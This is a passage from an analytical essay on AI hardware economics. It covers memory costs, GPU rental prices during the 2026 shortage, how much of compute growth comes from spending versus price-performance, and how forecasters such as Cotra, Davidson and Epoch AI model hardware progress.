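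Memory's share very probably rose. If only the cost of memory is uncertain, the ranges for the two quarters are 48–56% and 60–67%, which do not overlap. They overlap only if Epoch AI is wrong about every component at once, in opposite directions. The rise does not measure the change in memory's price, though, because designers have also put more memory in each chip.

When memory makes up most of an accelerator's manufacturing cost, a new process node can benefit buyers much less than its density suggests. Suppose a node doubles the computing speed of a given area of silicon but makes that silicon 50% more expensive. An accelerator that cost $100 to make, including $13 for logic and $63 for memory, would then cost $106.50, and its speed per manufacturing dollar would be 1.88 times as high. But a chip that calculates twice as fast may need twice as much memory to run at full speed. The accelerator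 would then cost $169.50, and its speed per manufacturing dollar would be only 1.18 times as high.

Then memory became scarce. In the first quarter of 2026, contract prices for two common kinds of ordinary DRAM were on track to reach four and five times their level a year earlier, according to *The Great GPU Shortage*, a report by the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis. Memory makers can move capacity between ordinary DRAM and HBM, so a shortage of one tends to spread to the other. In July 2026, the Los Angeles Times' *With token prices collapsing and regulation rising, AI’s pricing power looks fragile* reported that both HBM and the best GPUs had sold out for the rest of the year.

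The memory shortage raised the price of complete systems. Liu, in *Why GPU Server Prices Are Unpredictable*, attributes a rapid rise in the price of Nvidia's AI servers to demand for scarce memory and other components. In August, Nvidia's biggest customers learned that many server prices would rise by more than 15%, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in AInauten's *Nvidia Notifies Customers About AI-Related Price Hikes*. SemiAnalysis found that server makers had raised prices early in the year by much more than their costs had risen. Some datacenter operators responded by delaying or abandoning projects, so the shortage also reduced the number of accelerators in use.

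The effect of such an increase on the B200's price depends on the margin Nvidia accepts. If HBM doubled in price, the chip would cost about $10,000 to make, including the memory lost in failed packages. Nvidia could keep the price at $35,000 and let its margin on the chip fall from 82% to 71%. It could add the extra $3,600 to the price, raising it by 10%. Or it could keep its 82% margin by raising the price to about $55,000.

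Nvidia seems to expect memory to stay scarce. Its commitments to buy supplies and manufacturing capacity rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, mostly for memory in the coming years, according to Libnanews' *Nvidia*. Orders of that size give memory makers a reason to build factories, which could eventually lower the memory prices that AI demand has raised. Meanwhile, gamers, who once paid for the GPU's development, are losing out. eTeknix's *New NVIDIA B300 Chip Orders Face Up to 40-Week Delays* reports that memory makers are favouring servers over graphics cards, which could delay Nvidia's next gaming series.

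### Old chips became more expensive to rent

Many AI developers rent accelerators by the hour or the year from large cloud companies or from smaller specialists called neoclouds. Rents react to a shortage faster than purchase prices do.

An ageing chip should normally become cheaper to rent. If new chips offer 37% more computing per dollar each year, an old one has to rent for about 27% less each year to compete. The table compares this rule with the rent for an H100 on a one-year contract, using the midpoints of the price ranges in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*:

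| Period | Rent per hour | Rent if it had followed the 37% trend since early 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | $3.05 | $3.05 |
| Q1 2024 | $2.80 | $2.32 |
| Q1 2025 | $1.95 | $1.69 |
| October 2025 | $1.70 | $1.37 |
| January 2026 | $1.78 | $1.27 |
| March 2026 | $2.35 | $1.20 |
| April 2026 | $2.40 | $1.17 |

Until late 2025, the rent fell roughly as the trend implied, though somewhat more slowly. A slower fall is expected because part of the rent pays for electricity and buildings, which do not get cheaper when chips improve. The rent then rose 41% in six months, to about twice the trend value. SemiAnalysis attributes the increase to demand for AI agents and video generation, and to server projects that operators had delayed.

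For newer chips, the only index that covers the whole period comes from Liquid Compute, a startup building an exchange for computing capacity. In that index, the rent for a B300 rose 70%, from $4.55 an hour in late November 2025 to $7.72 at the end of October 2026, according to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*.

Other indexes also rose, but by very different amounts. Ornn, which tracks computing prices, found that between January and late October 2026 rents rose by 160% for the H200, 120% for the B200 and 35% for the H100. Even the A100, released in 2020, cost more than at the start of the year, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026) reports that Silicon Data, another price tracker, recorded a much smaller increase for the B200, from just under $5 in January to $5.50–5.80 in August.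 Ornn's longer period explains some of the gap, but the indexes also cover different suppliers and contract lengths.

Posted prices may not reflect a shortage. SemiAnalysis's composite index for the H100, which combines many kinds of rental, stayed near $2.80 from July 2025 to March 2026, while the rent on one-year contracts first fell and then rose steeply. Companies that rent out chips on demand usually keep their prices fixed and run out of stock, and by February 2026 they had no H100s left.

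Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, said in November that companies renewing multi-year rentals of Hopper chips had also agreed to pay more, up to twice the original rate. Nvidia benefits when investors think old chips hold their value, but the indexes also show rental prices rising.

### The reports of unsold servers

The market then seemed to turn. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported a sudden excess of supply in an article that HeadTopics' *NVIDIA製AI半導体の売れ残り発生、レンタル価格30-40%下落で市場変化* dates to 30 November 2026. NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？* gives the details:

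| Source | Type of rental | Reported fall |
|---|---|---|
| An executive at a company that runs AI models for customers | Multi-year contracts for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips | 30–40% in recent weeks |
| Eugene Cheah, chief executive of Featherless AI | Three- to five-year contracts for two Blackwell chips | Up to 20% below the October average |
| Ornn | B200 on demand | 8.8% from 8 to 24 November |

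Sellers made up 59% of the participants at an event for trading rental contracts, and buyers only 23%.

At least part of the fall had a political cause. Liquid Compute's rent for the B300 dropped 7% between the end of October and 24 November, to $7.19. Its chief executive, Ronit Jain, connected this to new American restrictions on advanced chips in Southeast Asia and on renting them to Chinese companies. Datacenters in Asia lost customers they had expected and offered the capacity to American buyers instead. This added supply lowers rents in America without any fall in the world's demand for computing.

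News from early December suggests a smaller change than The Information's headline does. World Journal's *AI開發商後悔租借太多算力 開始轉售彌補損失* reports that some AI companies were reselling rented computing capacity they did not need. It also cites a TechCrunch article of 3 December in which SemiAnalysis, Silicon Data and Ornn all described rents as fairly stable. On 4 December, TMTPost's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%* reported Silicon Data figures showing that the short-term rent for a B200 was 28% higher in November than in May. Supply-chain sources cited by eTeknix said new orders for B300s still took 26 to 40 weeks to arrive, which would be odd if there were a general glut.

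The indexes may be slow to show the largest reported falls, because they rely heavily on neoclouds and those falls are in multi-year contracts negotiated privately. But the 30–40% fall the executive reported is one person's account of some chips. Even a 35% fall from the rent at the end of October would have left the B300 at about $5 an hour, more than it cost a year earlier.

### Cycles around the trend

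Something similar happened in early 2024. Knight reported in *Nvidia AI GPU buyers are selling surplus hardware as supply constraints ease* that the wait for Nvidia's AI chips had shrunk from 11 months to three or four and that some owners were reselling H100s. The one-year rent for an H100 then fell by 39% before the next shortage began in late 2025. Sales of computing power kept growing quickly throughout, so falling rents and reports of surplus chips don't necessarily mean the AI boom is over.

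A few weeks of falling rents are even less informative. In May 2026, Ornn's rent for the H200 dropped from $7 to about $4 in three weeks, according to BeInCrypto's *Nvidia’s Most Important Rental Chip Just Got 40% Cheaper*. But by late October it was 160% higher than in January.

Rents on longer contracts suggest that people in the market also expected the shortage to pass. Between May and November 2026, the rent for a B200 rose by 28% for short-term rentals, 22% for 12-month contracts and 14% for 24-month contracts, according to Silicon Data. If people had expected rents to stay high for two years, all three would have risen by about the same percentage.

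Most of the movement in rents therefore looks like cycles around the technical trend. The H100's rent rose by 41% even though the chip's performance had not changed and no new process node had been cancelled. Such a cycle can matter more than the trend in a forecast of one to three years, because a doubling of rents offsets more than two years of progress at 37% a year. It matters much less over ten years, as long as rents eventually return to the trend.

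Memory is the most likely exception. HBM's share of component spending was already rising two years before the shortage, and Nvidia is signing contracts for years ahead. If memory makers keep expanding more slowly than AI demand grows, accelerators could stay expensive for most of a decade, and a forecaster would have to treat the effect of demand on prices as part of the trend.

### How much of the growth comes from money

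Quantity has grown much more steadily than rents. Computing power sold has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Growth shows some signs of having slowed further, but Epoch AI does not consider them statistically significant. They may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips, which brought in nearly $20 billion in their first full quarter of shipments.

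The amount of computing power sold equals spending times price-performance. It grew 2.5-fold a year, while price-performance has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023, so spending grew about 1.7-fold a year. Because the two factors multiply, the fair way to compare them is in doublings. Computing power sold doubled 1.32 times a year. Better price-performance accounted for 0.58 of those doublings, or 44%, and higher spending accounted for 0.75, or 56%.

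The split depends on which measure of price-performance goes into the division:

| Computing power | Growth per year | Price-performance growth | Spending growth | Share due to price-performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips sold since 2024 | 2.5-fold | 1.49-fold (2023–2025) | 1.7-fold | 44% |
| Chips sold since 2024 | 2.5-fold | 1.37-fold (earlier long-run rate) | 1.8-fold | 34% |
| Leading AI supercomputers, 2019–2025 | 2.5-fold | 1.3-fold | 1.9-fold | 30% |

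Spending accounts for more of the growth than price-performance in every row, but the result in the first row is uncertain. The price-performance series runs from early 2023 to the end of 2025, while the sales figures begin in 2024 and continue into 2026. The price-performance estimate also has a wide confidence interval, and at the upper end, 66% a year, price-performance would account for 55% of the growth.

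The figures for supercomputers come from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which also splits the growth into the number of chips and the speed of each chip. In the leading systems, both grew 1.6-fold a year. Hardware costs grew 1.9-fold a year, so the cost per chip rose by about 19% a year. Attributing half of the growth to better technology would therefore be an overestimate, because some of the extra speed per chip came from buying more expensive chips.

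Nvidia's accounts suggest that spending has recently contributed even more to the growth in computing power. Its datacenter revenue grew 2.1-fold in the year to October 2026. If all spending on AI chips had grown that fast while computing power sold grew 2.5-fold, price-performance would have improved by only about 19%. Nvidia is just one seller, and its revenue includes networking equipment, but one would expect slower improvement in a year of scarce memory and rising server prices.

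Some of this spending depends on Nvidia's own money. Nvidia has made conditional agreements worth up to $32 billion with companies that rent out computing power. Sales to the largest cloud companies grew 71% over the year, according to Libnanews, while sales to other datacenter customers, including neoclouds, almost tripled. Demand that relies on Nvidia's financing could shrink quickly if lenders and investors became more cautious.

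### Cheaper computing can raise spending

The 44% is an accounting share, and the causal share could be higher or lower. If computing became no cheaper, AI developers might spend less on it, because fewer uses would be worth the cost. They might also spend more, if they needed a certain amount of computing whatever the price. The elasticity of demand determines which effect is larger. With an elasticity of e, price-performance growth of 1.49-fold a year would by itself raise purchases by 1.49^e:

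| Elasticity | Growth in purchases caused by better price-performance | Share of the 2.5-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.22-fold | 22% |
| 1 | 1.49-fold | 44% |
| 1.8 | 2.05-fold | 78% |

The accounting share is right only if the elasticity is 1. If it is 1.8, as Irwin and Klenow assumed for DRAM, better chips would have caused most of the growth, because they would also have attracted most of the new spending.

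Nobody has a reliable estimate of the price elasticity of demand for AI computing. SemiAnalysis, itself an enthusiastic user of AI tools, described demand in early 2026 as relatively inelastic because the tools can return five to ten times what they cost, so users would keep paying if rental prices rose. Late in the year, according to World Journal, figures from the AI marketplace OpenRouter and the payments company Ramp showed that total AI spending was flat, partly because people had not increased their use enough to make up for lower prices. If nothing else had changed, flat spending at falling prices would mean an elasticity of about 1.

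Those prices are for tokens, the units of text AI companies charge for, and they can fall for reasons unrelated to hardware, such as more efficient models. According to Kress, token prices fell by nearly 60% between May and November 2026. Over the same months, the short-term rent for a B200 rose by more than a quarter.

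## How forecasts of AI compute treat hardware progress

Forecasters of AI compute usually multiply projected spending by projected price-performance. Many project the two separately, arguing at length about how much AI developers will spend but extrapolating chip improvement from a past trend. Others use equations in which chips improve faster when companies spend more on research.

### A rate that depends only on the date

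Ajeya Cotra took the simplest approach in her 2020 report on AI timelines. She compared the computation that developers could afford with several guesses at how much they would need, including one that starts from the capacity of the human brain. Her assumption about hardware amounts to this formula, up to a ceiling of 10²⁴:

**FLOP per dollar in year t = 4 × 10¹⁷ × 2^((t − 2025) ÷ 2.5)**

FLOP here means a number of operations, and FLOP/s is the number performed per second. If price-performance doubles every 2.5 years, it grows 32% a year and would reach the ceiling around 2078.

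The rate of hardware progress in Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines mostly continues past trends. Cotra hoped that new technologies such as optical computing would keep prices falling, and she thought her hardware forecast was fairly unreliable after 2040. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* reports that she spent relatively little time on price-performance because she worked mostly on estimating how much computation a transformative AI system would need.

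Cotra's forecast treats spending separately from hardware progress. The most expensive training run costs $1 billion in 2025, and the cost doubles every two years until it reaches about $200 billion, around 2040. After that it grows only 3% a year, in line with the economy. FLOP per dollar doubles every 2.5 years throughout. The whole chip market need not slow down when spending on one company's largest training run does, but if it did, Cotra's formula could not represent that.

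Epoch AI also separated spending from hardware progress in an interactive model of when developers could train a transformative system. Users set investment and hardware price-performance independently, and the model multiplies them to get the computation available each year. *Predicting GPU Performance* (2022), by Hobbhahn and Besiroglu, models the technology in more detail, projecting GPU speed from transistor size and the number of cores. Both improve until transistors reach a physical limit. In this projection, spending affects neither the limit nor how fast chips approach it. Nesov's projection also treats hardware progress as independent of spending, since price-performance keeps growing 1.4-fold a year after budgets level off.

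### A rate that depends on research

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, extended Cotra's framework and replaced her fixed rate with an equation from growth theory. He fitted it to historical data on hardware research and found that each doubling of cumulative research spending had come with about five doublings of FLOP per dollar:

**FLOP per dollar = c × K⁵**

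Here K is all the money ever spent on hardware research, and c is a constant. If R is this year's research spending, K grows at the rate R ÷ K, so FLOP per dollar grows at 5 × R ÷ K.

This is Bloom and colleagues' equation in another form. Since K is proportional to the fifth root of FLOP per dollar, growth is proportional to R × (FLOP per dollar)^(−0.2), which gives a β of 0.2. Their figures for transistors imply the same value. The agreement is reassuring, but both estimates come from decades in which the amount of research kept rising.

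When Davidson wrote, cumulative spending was growing by about 5% a year. He expected annual spending to grow by about 17% a year once companies and governments "woke up" to AI's economic potential. He based this guess on past growth in hardware research and in American defence and space research after the Second World War.

Cumulative spending responds slowly to a bigger annual budget. In Davidson's calculation, its growth passes 10% only after about eight years. FLOP per dollar therefore doubles about every three years at first and speeds up later. The table applies his equation to other budgets, starting with annual research at 5% of the cumulative total:

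| Annual research spending | Cumulative spending after ten years | Gain in FLOP per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Halves at once, then stays flat | 1.25-fold | 3-fold |
| Stays flat | 1.5-fold | 8-fold |
| Grows 5% a year | 1.65-fold | 12-fold |
| Grows 17% a year | 2.3-fold | 67-fold |

These gains don't account for the delay between research and finished chips, which Davidson included in his full model. The last row is the least certain, because it depends on each extra dollar buying as much progress when spending rises quickly as it did in decades when spending rose more slowly. Davidson doubted that the industry could make good use of a sudden jump in funding.

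In his model, AI systems also do some of the research. If investment doubles the human contribution and AI doubles the output again, research effort rises fourfold. In 2025, Forethought, a research organisation, examined this loop, in which AI systems improve chip technology and the better chips run more AI systems. The loop has little to do with how many chips AI developers buy today, but if AI becomes good at chip research, forecasts that assume a fixed rate of hardware progress could be badly wrong.

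Hardware progress is only partly endogenous in Davidson's model. It depends on research, but Davidson chose how fast research grows instead of deriving that growth from the sales of Nvidia or TSMC. A user who wants to model a stall in AI spending therefore has to decide separately how far research budgets would fall.

It also doesn't cover how demand affects prices. Davidson wrote in a footnote to the full *Takeoff speeds report* that heavy demand for AI chips could push their prices back up, but that he had not analysed by how much. H100 rents rose 41% between October 2025 and April 2026, which is the kind of effect he left out.

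Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) goes further and makes spending an output of the model. It models the whole economy, with an imaginary planner who divides resources among consumption, ordinary capital, computing capital (chips, factories and datacenters), and research on hardware and software. Hardware research makes chips more efficient, up to a limit that the user can change. AI then automates tasks, the economy grows, and the planner has more to invest in AI. Building capacity very quickly costs extra, so a surge of investment buys less capacity than a steady rise.

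In *GATE*, a stall in AI spending therefore needs a cause, such as lower returns from automation, and the same cause would reduce research on chips. The fixed-rate forecasts lack this link. But *GATE*'s planner, who maximises everybody's long-run consumption, is a poor stand-in for chip companies, which capture only part of the benefit of their research. An optional setting accounts for this by making the planner undervalue research. *GATE* also avoids assumptions about how chip markets are organised, so it would be a poor guide to how a change in Nvidia's margin would affect price-performance.

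### Counting silicon instead of dollars

The compute forecast for AI 2027 starts from the supply of chips. In Romeo Dean's *Compute Forecast*, the growth of computing capacity comes from better chips and from more of them, with chips improving 1.35-fold a year. In his exchange with Nesov, romeo set out the same approach for a single training run:

**growth of training compute = growth of FLOP/s per mm² × growth of chip area produced × growth of the share used in one run**

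For the following three years he put these at 1.35, 1.65 and 1.5, which multiply to about 3.3-fold growth a year. Spending enters the forecast only through the chip area and the share, while the 1.35 is a trend. The AI Futures model, which some of the same people released in December 2025, also takes compute growth as an input and allows for a slowdown in investment.

Romeo's equation does not include price, so a forecaster using it does not have to account for changes in Nvidia's margin. When a shortage raises that margin, spending rises and price-performance falls, but the amount of silicon stays the same. A forecaster who multiplies dollars by FLOP per dollar has to get both changes right.

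Romeo suggested that Nesov had assumed fixed profit margins, whereas he expected margins to collapse once investment slows. In Romeo's own forecast to 2045, a one-time fourfold gain from Nvidia's shrinking margin helps keep price-performance growing about 1.4-fold a year. Spread over 20 years, the fourfold gain adds about 7% a year. Nesov replied that avoidable margins were at most 60% of the cost of a training system, so removing them would bring his 22.5-year projection forward by less than three years.

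Romeo and Nesov forecast almost the same total growth after 2028, about 1.55-fold. Romeo multiplied 1.3-fold growth in production by 1.2-fold growth in efficiency, and Nesov multiplied 1.1-fold growth in investment by 1.4-fold growth in price-performance. Their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, since Nesov added the 1.1 during the discussion and neither calculated how much chip research the lower spending would support.

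The forecasts differ most clearly in what would happen to hardware if AI spending stalled:

| Forecast | What sets the pace of hardware | Effect of a stall in AI spending |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra | The date, up to a ceiling | None |
| Nesov | The date | None |
| romeo | The date, plus a one-time fall in margins | Margins fall sooner, so buyers gain for a while |
| Davidson | Cumulative research spending | Progress slows if research budgets also slow |
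| *GATE* | Research that a planner chooses | Depends on why spending stalled |

### How the older forecasts did

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten, judges Cotra and Davidson "pretty close" on both spending and FLOP per dollar, based on a comparison John Crox made in 2025 with Epoch AI's data. Their large error was in software. They expected better algorithms to make training about 30% more efficient each year, but the measured rate was about 200%. By the essay's figures, they expected the combined effect of hardware, spending and algorithms to grow 3.6-fold a year, and it grew 10.7-fold. Algorithms account for about three-quarters of that gap, measured in doublings.

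A forecast that is "pretty close" overall can still contain errors that cancel out, so price-performance and spending can be checked separately against Cotra's figures for 2025. In the first quarter of 2025, an H100 rented for about $1.95 an hour on a one-year contract. It performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second in 16-bit formats, and if a training run used 40% of that, a dollar bought about 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released that February, cost about $400 million to train.

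| | Cotra's forecast for 2025 | Early 2025 | Outcome ÷ forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 7 × 10¹⁷ | 1.8 |
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion | $400 million | 0.4 |
| FLOP in that run | 4 × 10²⁶ | 3 × 10²⁶ | 0.7 |

Cotra underestimated hardware price-performance and overestimated spending, so her forecast of compute, the product of the two, was almost right. This comparison is rough because it ignores inflation, the 40% figure is an assumption, and more expensive runs later in the year would bring spending closer to her forecast. An earlier check gives a similar result for hardware. In Davidson's full report, an A100 rents for $1 an hour and performs about 10¹⁴ operations a second, which works out to 3.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, compared with 2.3 × 10¹⁷ for 2023 from Cotra's formula.

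Davidson's equation did slightly worse on hardware than Cotra's fixed rate. It predicted a doubling every three years, or 26% growth a year, but growth measured at constant precision from 2023 to 2025 was 36–40% a year. Over three years, the forecast would be too low by a factor of about 1.3. His guess of 17% annual growth in research looks better, since TSMC's operating expenses, which include research, rose 22% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. The period is too short to be strong evidence against the equation, because research from the boom has barely reached finished chips.

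Other forecasters made much larger errors about spending. The median participant in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 forecasting exercise, expected the most expensive training run of 2030 to cost about $100 million. GPT-4.5 cost four times as much, five years before that date. Romeo's 2025 estimates of chip quality and chip area imply that the computing capacity produced for AI would grow about 2.2-fold a year. Epoch AI has measured slightly faster growth in computing power sold, at 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

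Assuming fixed rates of hardware progress has so far caused errors of less than twofold. But AI spending rose throughout the period, and none of these forecasts has been tested by a stall. A blogger called Nostalgebraist objected early on that Cotra's whole model amounted to assuming that Moore's law continues. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* answers that AI seems likely to reach human level before Moore's law breaks down, so the assumption did not matter much. That is a good defence of a forecast for the 2030s, but it doesn't support the part of Cotra's forecast that runs to 2100, which depends mostly on the assumption.

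Hobbhahn, whom the essay quotes, thought Cotra's model was overconfident because it used a single halving time for the price of compute, when it should have used a range that changes over time. His criticism applies to short forecasts as well.

### Ten years at three rates

Small differences in the annual rate become large over a decade. The rates below are illustrative, and the 1.1 in particular is not an estimate of what a stall would do:

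| Price-performance | Gain after ten years |
|---|---|
| 1.37-fold a year throughout | 23-fold |
| 1.49-fold a year throughout | 54-fold |
| 1.37-fold a year for three years, then 1.1-fold, as if AI spending had stalled | 5-fold |

The highest and lowest results differ by a factor of 11. The choice between two measured rates accounts for a factor of 2.3, and that choice depends largely on how researchers count shorter number formats. The stall accounts for the remaining factor of 4.6.

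In Davidson's equation, growth is proportional to the year's research spending, so that spending would have to fall by about 70% for growth to drop to 1.1-fold a year. If research spending merely stopped growing after the third year, FLOP per dollar would still rise 16-fold over the decade. Even 16-fold may be too low because of the industry's long lead times.

Spending is uncertain by a similar amount. Suppose it grows 1.7-fold a year for three years, as it has recently. If it then grows 1.3-fold a year for the remaining seven years, it ends the decade at 31 times its starting level. If it instead stays flat after the first three years, it ends at 4.9 times, and if it halves and stays there, at 2.5 times. The highest and lowest outcomes differ by a factor of 13.

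The two uncertainties are not independent, though, and this is where a separate hardware forecast can mislead:

| Spending after year three | Price-performance | Compute bought in year ten |
|---|---|---|
| Grows 1.3-fold a year | 1.37-fold a year throughout | 720 times as much |
| Flat | 1.37-fold a year throughout | 114 times as much |
| Flat | Research also goes flat, in Davidson's equation | 78 times as much |
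| Flat | 1.1-fold a year after year three | 25 times as much |

If a forecaster changes only the spending, the stall lowers the forecast by a factor of 6. The factor rises to 9 if research is also flat, and to 29 if price-performance also improves at 1.1-fold a year.

Falling margins could reverse the sign of the error. If Nvidia's margin on a chip fell from 80% to 50%, buyers would pay 2.5 times less for it. That would turn the 16-fold gain from flat research into a 40-fold gain, more than the 23-fold gain on the old trend. Datacenters, networking and electricity would not get cheaper by the same factor, but a forecaster who expects a stall still needs to account for margins as well as lower the price-performance rate.

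### Where a fixed rate is good enough

For three to five years ahead, a fixed rate is adequate for the technology, though not for rents.

A fixed rate can also work over ten years if the forecast assumes that AI spending will keep growing roughly as it has, because the measured trend already includes whatever past spending contributed to chip progress. The forecaster is then making the same assumption about spending in both the spending forecast and the rate of hardware progress, and it helps to state it.

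Errors in a hardware forecast also matter less when everything else is growing quickly. If price-performance turns out to be 4.6 times lower than forecast, developers make up the difference in about 14 months while training compute grows 3.6-fold a year. If spending is flat and price-performance grows only 1.1-fold a year, making up the same difference takes another 16 years. Flat research leaves a smaller gap of about 1.5-fold, which takes just under two years to close. A separate hardware forecast is therefore most reliable for short AI timelines and least reliable for scenarios in which AI progress slows because money runs out.

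The problem is hardest to avoid in estimates of a policy's effects. Suppose AI developers fund a third of all chip research, and a tax then halves their spending for ten years. If hardware is assumed to improve at a fixed rate, they end up buying half as much compute as they would have without the tax. In Davidson's equation, the tax also cuts chip research by a sixth throughout, so after ten years FLOP per dollar is about a third lower and they buy only a third as much compute.
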